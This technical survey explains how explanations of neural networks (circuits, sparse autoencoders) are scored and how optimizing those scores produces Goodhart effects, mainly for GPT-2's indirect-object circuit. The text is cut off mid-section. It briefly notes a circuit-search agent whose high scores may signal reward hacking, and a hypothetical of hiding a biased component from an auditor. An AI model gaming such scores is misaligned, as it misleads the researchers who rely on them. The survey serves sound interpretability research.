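# Goodhart effects when explanations of neural networks are optimized for their own quality scores

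## How explanations of a network are scored, and what optimizing the score can do

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, examine a neural network's internal computation to find out how it produces its outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a network, and researchers cannot understand the network by reading those numbers directly. They instead propose simplified accounts, called explanations. An explanation can be a short list of the parts that carry out a task, a breakdown of the internal signals into meaningful pieces, or an English sentence describing what one part responds to.

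An explanation can be persuasive but wrong, and for a large network there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. Researchers therefore give explanations numerical scores, and often have a computer search for the explanation that scores best. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to track it less well once someone optimizes it. An explanation found by such a search may score well because it is correct or for some other reason, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

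### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and one feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

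No component overwrites the vector. Each one computes an output and adds it to what is already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because each component adds its output to the sum, a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 added, even if the layers in between did nothing with it. An activation is the value of any internal quantity on a particular input, such as one head's output or the residual stream after layer 6. After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a token whose logit is 1.39 higher than another's is four times as probable.

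### Circuits and their scores

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a given task. The best-known example is for a task called indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to Rai and colleagues, the team that first analyzed this task identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit. The team also described what the heads do. "Name mover" heads, for instance, attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. Anyone who proposes a circuit is therefore claiming that its components are enough to do the task and that they do it in the way described.

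To test whether a circuit is enough to produce the model's usual answer, researchers ablate everything outside it and see whether the model still gives that answer. They have to choose what replaces each ablated component's output, and the choice can change the circuit's score a lot. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input, such as the same sentence with different names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that averages and resampled values delete only what varies between sentences (which name comes next) and keep what is constant (that a name comes next). Even an average can be a value the component never outputs. If its activations lie on a circle, for example, their mean is at the centre, where no real activation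 falls.

The usual score for the names task is logit difference recovered:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (circuit's logit for the right name − its logit for the wrong name) ÷ (the same difference in the full model)

Suppose the full model puts the logit of "Mary" 4 above that of "John", and the circuit alone puts it 3 above. The circuit then recovers 75%. The 26-head circuit recovered 87% in the original measurement. If a circuit puts "John" above "Mary", its score is negative. If it puts "Mary" further above "John" than the model does, its score exceeds 100%, so a higher score doesn't always mean a closer match to the model.

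A second common score compares the whole list of probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the full model to the circuit is a sum over all tokens:

KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability the full model gives a token and q the probability the circuit gives it. Zero means identical predictions. Say the model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.09.

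The two scores can rank circuits very differently. The circuit just described recovers only 29% of the logit difference. Another circuit might give "Mary" a probability of 0.08, "John" 0.02 and the word "the" the remaining 0.9. It still makes "Mary" four times as probable as "John", so it recovers 100% of the logit difference, but its KL divergence is 2.3, about 25 times that of the first circuit. A search for the best circuit would therefore prefer a different one depending on which score the researcher chose.

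The complete model matches itself perfectly, so a high score is informative only if the circuit is also small. Rai and colleagues list two further criteria that researchers use: minimality (every part of the circuit is necessary) and completeness (the circuit leaves out nothing that the model uses). Automated methods build the trade-off between size and score into the search. Subnetwork Probing, one of the methods that Miller and colleagues tested, uses gradient descent, a series of many small adjustments, to learn a mask that switches off as many of the model's components as possible while keeping the KL divergence low. Because the divergence is part of the objective, a low final value is what the procedure is designed to produce.

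### Sparse dictionaries and their scores

Finding a circuit of attention heads does not show what the signals between the heads mean. Reading individual neurons' activations rarely helps, because one neuron may respond to both French text and Base64 code. The favoured hypothesis, superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has neurons, each as a direction across many neurons.

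Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover those directions. An encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix, adds a constant and sets every negative result to zero. Out comes a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each place in the list is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in the original space. A decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its value, to give a reconstruction x̂. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for such dictionaries, write the standard training objective as

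loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latents' values)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes activity so that few latents are active at a time; the average number of active latents is called L0. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest latents. Anyone who then interprets the dictionary is claiming that the activation is a sum of a few meaningful parts and that the latents are those parts, but the formula doesn't measure meaning. According to Karvonen and colleagues, there are no labels for a language model's true internal features, and researchers train on sparsity and reconstruction as proxies.

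Explained variance measures how well the dictionary rebuilds the activations. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives it as

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (mean of ‖x − μ‖²)

with μ the average activation. If activations lie at a mean squared distance of 50 from their average, and the reconstructions miss them by a mean squared distance of 10, the dictionary explains 1 − 10 ÷ 50 = 0.8 of the variance.

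Some of the missing 20% might matter a great deal to the model and some not at all. Loss recovered addresses this by putting the reconstruction back into the network. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) spells out the protocol. The experimenter runs the model on text three times: untouched, with the residual stream at one layer set to zero, and with the stream at that layer replaced by the dictionary's reconstruction. Each run yields a cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

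loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − untouched loss)

If a model's loss is 3.0 when untouched, 3.2 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations, and 12.0 when zeros replace them, the reconstruction recovers 8.8 of the 9.0 difference between zeros and the untouched model, or 98%. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a companion score based on KL divergence. It equals one minus the ratio of the divergence caused by the reconstruction to the divergence caused by zeros.

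The 98% overstates the dictionary's quality, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Against a milder baseline with a loss of 5.0, the same dictionary would recover 1.8 ÷ 2.0, or 90%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a real example, a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

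Experimenters commonly compute these scores on fresh text; the *Expander* protocol uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that were not used to train the dictionary. This guards against a dictionary that has merely memorized its training data. But if a researcher trains fifty dictionaries and publishes the one with the best loss recovered, the score is not an outside check, even on fresh text, because it helped select the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues describe a field that works much like this, with most new designs judged by reconstruction at a given sparsity, and they found that gains on that measure did not reliably carry over to their other tests.

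### The same result by different steps

Except for the sparsity term, every score so far compares one result with another, either two predictions or an activation and its reconstruction. These comparisons leave a gap when the explanation is about how a network computes something. Sorting a list is a good example of this gap.

Bubble sort and selection sort both sort any list correctly, so by a test that checks only the returned list, bubble sort is a perfect explanation of a machine that runs selection sort. But the explanation can give wrong predictions when the machine is disturbed, for example by stopping it after one pass. Bubble sort moves along the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, so one pass turns 3, 2, 4, 1 into 2, 3, 1, 4. Selection sort swaps the smallest number into first place, so one pass gives 1, 2, 4, 3. Someone who believed the machine ran bubble sort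 would expect the largest number, 4, at the end of the list, but would find 3.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, uses sorting algorithms to introduce mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reaches its result by the same steps as the model. This matters because two mechanisms that agree on ordinary inputs may give different results on unusual ones, where people would most like to rely on an explanation. Comparing intermediate steps as well as the final answer is a partial safeguard. Olah remarks that if two sorting programs must have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same program. This supports replacing a network one layer at a time and checking each layer's output, though Olah also constructs a case in which even this fails.

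How much the gap matters depends on whether the explanation is meant to model a representation or a computation, a distinction Olah draws. A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains. If its latents are understandable and sum to the activation, a reader may find the breakdown awkward to use but will not be misled about the contents. That view of autoencoders is fairly generous, since the latents can sum correctly and still divide the contents in the wrong places. In feature absorption, for example, a latent for "starts with S" fails to activate on some S-words because other latents cover them. A transcoder models the computation itself by predicting a layer's output from its input, so if it matches the output closely but uses the wrong steps, its explanation is false.

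### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split this idea into four mechanisms, which they describe in terms of a goal and a proxy. For explanations, the goal is a true account of the network and the proxy is the score.

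Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect proxy. If a researcher scores a thousand circuits on the same fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that circuit is probably better than most. But chance probably also raised its score on those prompts, so it will probably score lower on new ones. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable, because selecting for an inexact measure also selects for its errors.

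In the extremal form, optimization moves outside the range where anyone has observed the proxy and the goal to go together. Among dictionaries of ordinary size, better reconstruction at the same sparsity may well go with more meaningful latents. But a dictionary of unlimited size with one active latent at a time could keep a separate latent for every possible activation, and so reconstruct perfectly at the greatest possible sparsity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls the result "completely structure-less and uninteresting", and Karvonen and colleagues give the same example. Testing on fresh text, which exposes a circuit that scored well by chance, would not expose this problem, because the dictionary would also reconstruct the new activations perfectly.

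Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by editing the grade book. The change of baseline above is an example, because switching to zeros raises loss recovered from 90% to 98% without changing the dictionary. In a subtler version, the proxy and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies training language models against an automatic grader, notes that informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the grader may learn to reward length, and training against it may then produce longer answers that are no better. The same could happen with written descriptions of latents if careful study tends to produce long descriptions and the search then learns to pad them.

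Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. For example, an auditor might accept any circuit that recovers at least 90% of a lending model's behaviour. A lender could then hide the component that responds to the applicant's sex by generating many circuits that pass and submitting one that omits it. A plain gradient search for circuits involves no such party, so this form is the least relevant to ordinary research, unless the explanations come from a person or a language model with a stake in the score.

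### The arithmetic of picking the winner

The regressional form allows an exact calculation. Following the simple model in Manheim and Garrabrant, let each candidate explanation have a true quality and let

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A researcher draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

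The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The variances of quality and error add, so the score has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41, and the winning score should be about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. For normal variables, quality's expected share of a score equals its share of the variance, which is one half here, so the winner's expected quality is 2.3. This is well above the average of 0 for a candidate picked at random, though below the 3.24 expected if candidates were judged perfectly on quality.

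Now suppose the researcher searches a wider space of explanations, for instance by allowing masks on single neurons instead of only on whole heads. If this gives candidates more ways to score well for reasons other than quality, and the error's standard deviation rises to 3, the score's variance becomes 1 + 9 = 10 and its standard deviation about 3.16. The winning score rises to about 10.2, but quality now accounts for only a tenth of the variance, so the winner's expected quality falls to 1.0.

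| Candidates | Standard deviation of error | Expected winning score | Expected quality of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

In this model, searching harder in the same space still improves quality, as the row with a million candidates shows, although the gap between score and quality widens from 2.3 to 3.4. Switching to the noisier space doubles the score but makes the explanation worse.

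This calculation rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. The wider space might contain better explanations as well as more misleading ones. If the standard deviation of quality also rose to 3, the winner would score about 13.8 with an expected quality of 6.9, and the wider search would be well worth doing. The calculation cannot show whether extra freedom in a search adds more truth or more error, because that depends on the particular method. It also treats the candidates as independent draws, but circuits from one search procedure tend to resemble each other, so a thousand of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Finally, it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, but scores such as explained variance cannot exceed 1.

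The assumption that errors are normally distributed matters most. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normal. When extreme errors are much more common, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher-scoring candidates can tend to be worse among the top scorers. A search that occasionally finds a trick worth an enormous score would produce errors of this kind.

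*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional form is the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes" and discount the score in advance. In the example with equal spreads, this means halving the score. But a researcher who kept halving the score after moving to the noisier space would estimate the winner's quality at 5.1, which is five times too high. The right discount depends on the size of the errors, and researchers can learn that only by measuring quality independently of the score.

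### Changing the explanation or changing the model

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) applied Goodhart's law to an older type of explanation in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, before circuits and dictionaries were scrutinized in this way. Explanations of this older type highlight the words in a text that supposedly led a model to its prediction. They attacked two sets of scores for these explanations, each in a different way.

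One target was comprehensiveness, a score from the ERASER benchmark. It measures how much the model's confidence in its original prediction falls when the highlighted words are removed; a large drop suggests that those words mattered. Hsia and colleagues wrapped the model in a detector for texts with missing words. The wrapped model assigns zero confidence to the original prediction on such texts and behaves as before on normal ones. For film reviews, with highlights taken from the model's attention, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions stayed the same and the highlights barely changed. Even random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for the best genuine method without it.

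The other target, EVAL-X, measures how well a separate evaluator model predicts the correct label from the highlighted words alone. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the classifier's prediction. Hsia and colleagues built such explanations by highlighting the ten words in each review most typical of reviews with the predicted label, using no other information from the classifier. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's own 92.5% to pass the test.

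In the ERASER experiment the model changed while the explanations barely did, whereas in the EVAL-X experiment the model stayed fixed and the explanations changed. A researcher who searches for a circuit, a dictionary or a description also works with a fixed network. Training a network to look explainable raises separate questions, because a better score may then mean that the network has really become simpler, or that it has learned to behave differently under test. Neither can happen with a fixed network, so any gap between the score and the truth comes from the explanation and the scoring method.

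## How the score of GPT-2's indirect object circuit depends on the ablation

GPT-2 small uses a circuit of 26 attention heads to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". According to Miller and colleagues, this is the most studied circuit in a language model. When they retested it with small changes to the ablation, some changes raised its score well above the original 87% and others lowered it well below.

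### Finding the circuit by hand

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated their test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output. For each head, they swapped its direct contribution to the logits for the one it makes in a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. It fell most for three heads, the name movers. They next looked for the heads that influence where the name movers attend, then for the heads that influence those, until they reached the start of the sentence. In their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use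 this signal to steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name.

Negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is wrong. Backup name movers take over the copying only when the regular name movers are knocked out. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three regular name movers, the logit difference fell by just 5%.

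To measure faithfulness, "Interpretability in the Wild" kept the circuit's 26 heads at the token positions where its explanation uses them, ablated all other head outputs, and left the MLPs intact. Zero ablation gave noisy results, so the paper replaced the ablated outputs with their averages over sentences with three different names ("When John and Mary went to the store, Peter bought flowers for"). Averages over the ordinary test sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, because one does in every test sentence. The circuit reached a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

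Wang and colleagues did not think this was enough. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26 heads did, even though it leaves out heads that the model uses. So they also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compared the results. With randomly chosen heads, the results stayed close, but a search for sets that would separate them found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

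### Six choices in one test

Miller and colleagues identify six choices that together define a test of this kind.

| Choice | Options | Original test of the names circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs; heads with their three inputs separated; neurons; sparse features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or branches | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean or resampled | Mean over three-name sentences |
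| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a normal run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

A node is a component's whole output, so ablating it changes the input to every later component. An edge is the connection between two components, so ablating it changes only the input that one receives from the other. Suppose a researcher claims that head A feeds head B and B feeds head C. A node test keeps all three heads, so it also keeps any signal that passes directly from A to C, which the claim doesn't include. A branch is a complete path from input to output. Branches allow very strict tests, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so such tests are often impractical.

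The result expected from a correct circuit depends on both the direction of the intervention and the set of components it changes. If the experimenter runs a normal sentence, the model should still answer correctly when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and fail when the circuit is ablated. The experimenter can also run a corrupted sentence, such as one with three different names, and restore activations from the normal one. Restoring the circuit should bring back the right answer, and restoring everything else should not. Researchers have measured faithfulness both by ablating the rest of the model and by restoring the circuit, but restored signals can spread through connections that the circuit doesn't include.

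Miller and colleagues tabulated seven studies published between 2020 and 2023, and no two made the same six choices. The studies also used different metrics, with some using logit differences and others KL divergence or the share of correct answers.

### The same circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which matches that description more closely, the circuit recovered nearly 150% of the logit difference on average. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ignoring the distinction between token positions also lowered the scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) suggests that the scores may be this sensitive because different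 replacement values create different conditions for the remaining computation.

The score also depended on details that few readers would check. It was higher on sentences where the repeated name came first, and it rose with the number of three-name sentences used to compute each average. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% with only about four sentences per average. They suspect a mistake in the original code, which seems to have divided the intended number among all the templates. They guess that an average over so few sentences still pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

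The score also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing sentence by sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 7, and the circuit's are 2 and 5, averaging first gives 3.5 ÷ 4, or 88%. Dividing first gives the average of 200% and 71%, or 136%.

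Scores for single sentences vary enormously, with some above 10,000%, because the denominator is tiny when the model barely prefers the right name. The 87% is therefore partly the result of large overshoots and undershoots cancelling out. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which the circuit and the model differ most, and found that the circuit can behave quite unlike the model even on ordinary examples of the task.

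A poor result on a harsher test doesn't necessarily refute the original result. Variengien, a co-author of the original study, discussed a similar discrepancy with causal scrubbing, a strict test that resamples activations along whole paths. He attributed the discrepancy to two differences between the tests. Resampling was more destructive than averaging in this case, and the original test selected heads rather than paths.

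Two other circuits were just as sensitive to the choice of ablation. One of them is in a small four-layer model and completes the documentation of a Python function by naming the next argument. The researchers who found this circuit resampled whole heads, and the circuit alone was right on 58% of prompts, slightly more than the full model's 56%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit did much better if they replaced activations with averages than if they resampled them. Its score also fell sharply when they restricted it to the token positions its discoverers had specified.

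The other circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Resampling reduced its accuracy to zero, partly because the resampled activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so push the model towards a particular wrong answer. When averages replace every activation, the model can only guess among the three sports, and it is right about 33% of the time. The circuit's discoverers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either kind of replacement value, so their claim still holds.

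Newer circuits have the same problem. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resampling throughout. When averages replaced the resampled values, documentation circuits scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping connections with keeping whole components in five models on a copying task. Keeping only the connections that a discovery algorithm had selected under every condition tried gave accuracies of 12% to 62%, whereas keeping all outgoing connections of the same components gave 51% to 99%. In the largest model the gap was 85 percentage points.

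The coarser test gave the higher score in the copying task, but the finer test did in the names task. However, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, while the names circuit's score had risen past the point where higher is better.

### How a circuit can outscore its model

A circuit scores above 100% when ablation removes something that was lowering the logit difference. The negative name movers, which push against the right answer, could cause this. Suppose the helpful heads contribute 5 to the logit difference and these opposing heads contribute −1.44, for a total of 3.56. If ablation leaves the helpful heads untouched but cuts some of the signals that drive the opposing heads, the opposing heads might contribute only −0.5. The difference would then be 4.5, or 126% of the full model's.

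Researchers have traced one real case to the ablation. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should do worse when both names repeat, for example when a remark about Mary's good day comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. Wang and colleagues found that on such sentences the logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time.

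In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the circuit clearly outperformed the full model on variants of the task that repeat more than one name, even though it should struggle with them as well. In the full model, one of the steering heads splits its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John". The ablation removes the information that causes this split. In the circuit, the heads that detect repetition are active mainly at the second "John", so the steering head concentrates on "John" and the name movers avoid the wrong name.

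### One program, two correct circuits

These results would matter less if one ablation were the right one. Miller and colleagues examined whether one is by using Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that the experimenter knows exactly what the network computes. One program reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The compiled network has a connection from the input to its one active attention head, and the program uses only the position of each character from this connection.

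Positions are the same in every string, so resampling from another string changes nothing that the program needs, and the connection that supplies them can drop out of the circuit. Ablating with zeros deletes the positions, so the connection has to stay. Both circuits are correct, but for different tasks, since only the second task includes supplying the positions. An earlier study had judged three automated discovery algorithms, all based on resampling, against a reference circuit that assumed zeros, and the algorithms did fairly badly. After Miller and colleagues switched to a reference circuit that assumed resampling and made all three algorithms ablate connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

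The same reasoning applies to GPT-2's indirect object circuit. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, whereas with averages over sentences of the same form, it only has to include whatever determines which name. A description of mean ablation also needs to include which text the averages come from. A reader pointed out to Miller and colleagues that averages over ordinary web text should work as well as zeros for finding the larger circuit, and they agreed.

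### Settings that a researcher can tune

The options that Miller and colleagues list for their six choices combine into 384 possible tests, not counting the choice of score. Many of these would be odd or impractical, but the names experiment alone varied three choices (heads or connections, averages or resampling, all positions or specified ones), which makes eight tests, several of them easy to defend. A researcher who runs all eight and reports the result closest to 100% has improved the score without improving the circuit, which is an instance of causal Goodhart. A researcher could also settle on one test and then add and remove connections until the circuit passes. The circuit would then fit the task defined by that ablation, which may not be the task the researcher had in mind.

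Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation partly because its results were noisy. That is a sensible reason, but it lets results influence the choice of test, even without bad faith. There is no sign that they picked their settings to raise the score. Ablating connections, averaging over more sentences and dividing sentence by sentence would each have raised it, and they did none of these.

Miller and colleagues draw a milder conclusion. They argue that a circuit made of connections should be tested on connections, and that a circuit with specified token positions should be tested at those positions. Beyond that, they see no clearly correct method in many cases, so they ask researchers to state exactly which ablation they used and which task they expect the circuit to perform.

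The choice of ablation sometimes makes little difference to the conclusions. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated sequences, compared four ways of corrupting the input and found that the choice affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that circuits of whole heads and MLPs are not specific to their tasks, because removing one task's circuit harms a second task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit. This held whether they replaced activations with zeros or with averages. Still, a researcher can describe the ablation accurately and leave out seven other tests that gave worse results.

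### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A common test with settings fixed in advance removes that freedom. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, pair every input with a fixed counterfactual input, for example the same sentence with other names. The benchmark replaces activations outside the circuit with their values on the counterfactual, and then computes

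faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference − fully ablated model's) ÷ (full model's logit difference − fully ablated model's)

It does this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that researchers can't pick a size that favors their circuit. Two scores summarize the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best. Researchers submit their circuits to a leaderboard that uses a private test set, which for the names task contains names and objects absent from the public data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same terms, after which the leaderboard stayed open.

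Scores from different teams are now comparable, and a circuit that fits only the public sentences will do badly on the private ones. But the fixed test may not be the right one. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactual and the score define the task, as Miller and colleagues had argued.

CPR also has no upper limit, so a method can raise its score by finding circuits with a larger logit difference than the full model's. In the competition's results, one standard method has a CPR of 3.20 for the names task on Gemma-2, a Google model, which means its circuits averaged more than three times the full model's logit difference. The same method has an almost perfect CMD of 0.04 there. The two scores must come from different circuits, because a curve that averages 3.20 is on average at least 2.2 away from 1. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help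 with a task and CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm, so a high CPR is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. For the names task on GPT-2, the competition entry with the highest CPR scored 2.43, up from the standard method's 1.85, while CMD stayed at 0.03.

Not every paper has kept to the standard, either. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD as Mueller and colleagues define them, but *Query Circuits* (2025) introduces a clipped and reversed version of CMD, and *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) introduces a version of CPR that ignores the direction of an effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses mean ablation. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a test that removes the circuit from the intact model, because a circuit can be sufficient for a task even if other components would compensate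 for its loss, as GPT-2's backup name movers do. Several of these changes have good reasons behind them, but they also give researchers a choice of scores again.

Fixing the test's ablation also favours methods that search with the same ablation. One method that estimates the importance of each connection had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2's names task when it searched with counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it searched with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected such a difference, because searching with counterfactual activations is more similar to the test. The private test set doesn't remove this advantage, because it contains new sentences but uses the same ablation.

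The benchmark includes one model that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known circuit, so they could measure how often a method ranks a true connection above a false one (0.5 is chance). The version that searched with averages scored 0.78, and the version that used counterfactual activations scored 0.73. The best method on this model, at 0.81, also used counterfactual activations, so averages are not better in general. But the roughly tenfold advantage in CMD on GPT-2 did not carry over to this model.

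## When faithfulness prefers the worse of two circuits of equal size

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small. Nobody can test every subset of these, so researchers use automated methods to search for circuits, guided by a faithfulness score. They often use the same kind of score to choose among the resulting circuits. Both steps assume that of two equally large circuits, the one with the higher score is the better explanation.

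In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They found many pairs of circuits in which the higher-scoring one reproduced fewer of the model's answers.

### How automated methods search for circuits

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, starts with the whole model and works from the output back to the input. At each component it tries replacing one incoming connection's signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt. It removes the connection for good if

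KL divergence without the connection − KL divergence with it < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current circuit's divergence from the full model is 0.050. If removing a connection raises this to 0.054, the connection goes; if it would rise to 0.080, the connection stays. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried ACDC on a task called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 connections, and earlier researchers had found all of them by hand.

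Testing connections one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection from just two forward passes and one backward pass through the model:

estimated effect = (corrupted signal − normal signal) · (gradient of the loss)

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when the signal changes slightly. The researcher then builds a circuit from the connections with the largest estimates, positive or negative. These estimates are rough, and in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) they accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the true effects.

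One source of error is that changing a signal slightly can have no effect even when replacing it entirely has a large one. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal input. Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks they tried. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections.

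Edge-SP applies the objective of Subnetwork Probing to connections, aiming for a low KL divergence with few connections kept. Each connection has a mask value between 0 and 1 that blends its normal signal with its corrupted one, and the connections with the highest values form the circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduces a related method and defines the problem as minimizing KL divergence under a limit on the circuit's size.

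ACDC and Edge-SP optimize for faithfulness. EAP and EAP-IG only estimate what each connection contributes by itself, but researchers still compare the finished circuits by faithfulness.

Conmy and colleagues had already warned that searches can over-optimize a task score such as logit difference, so that the circuit outscores the model. In one early run on the names task, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the model's was about 3.55. They preferred KL divergence, but mask learning could lower it even in networks whose weights they had scrambled. They took this to suggest that mask learning is "somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist". For this reason, *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, treats a high score as possible reward hacking. One of its checks is that a random circuit of the same size should score badly.

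### Comparing the score with the model's answers

Geng and colleagues gave every circuit two numbers:

F = −(average KL divergence from the model to the circuit) on 100 validation prompts

Q = share of the model's answers that the circuit reproduces on 100 other prompts

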